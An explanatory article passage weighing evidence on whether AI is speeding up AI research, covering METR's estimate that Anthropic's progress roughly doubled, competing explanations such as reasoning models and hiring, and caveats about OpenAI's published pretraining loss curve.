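Anthropic seems to have sped up more. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, had staff there for 11 weeks between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the main estimate at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

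METR's staff tentatively attribute about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. They are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across the methods of analysis they tried, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning.

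Reasoning models, which reason at length before answering, are another plausible explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced these models. AI agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports the first part of this argument, since three of its four measures of AI ability sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, which gave models only five attempts at a task and no outside tools, did not.

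METR looked at staff numbers but did not isolate the effect of new recruits. If AI caused 80% of a 90% speed-up, 18 percentage points remain. Under the equation, with a *λ* of 0.5, research input would have to be 39% higher to explain them. That increase would have to exceed Anthropic's usual growth, because the company was already hiring during the earlier period. New talent could explain some of the remainder, but so could a better training method or nostalgebraist's delayed gains.

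### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The usual measure, called loss or log-perplexity, falls as predictions improve.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed for METR the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The loss is measured in natural logarithms, so a fall of 0.156 means that the model gives the correct next piece of text a probability about 17% higher on average, compared with 2% for a fall of 0.022.

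This doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast, because the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period of almost three years in which OpenAI's models became far more capable. Their progress must have come almost entirely from later training and from reasoning. Progress in that period was therefore slow only by this measure, which makes the later change look more dramatic.

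The record may also have technical faults. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, which can affect the score, and it admits the test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden bend in the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible.

In 2026, the loss broke from its earlier trend, but two indices of general ability did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized in a note of 5 December that the reason may be that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, the pieces of text they produce while working on a problem.

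A second company's record could help show whether a change happened across AI research or only at OpenAI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he warns that it has drawbacks as a basis for limits on AI development.

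Even if OpenAI's change is real, AI may not have caused it. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. For about two years, OpenAI had failed to make its pretraining runs larger, while its researchers kept finding improvements. When the company fixed the problem, it could use two years of ordinary human research at once and train on chips it previously couldn't use well. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the change as two years of research coming together.

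This explanation fits the timing, and gw treats it as the default but doesn't claim it is proven. If it is right, the bend in the curve is the delayed effect of earlier human research, and the effect of new recruits will also take time to show. A mathematician who joined OpenAI in the summer of 2026 and had a brilliant idea that autumn might not affect the company's loss curve until 2028.
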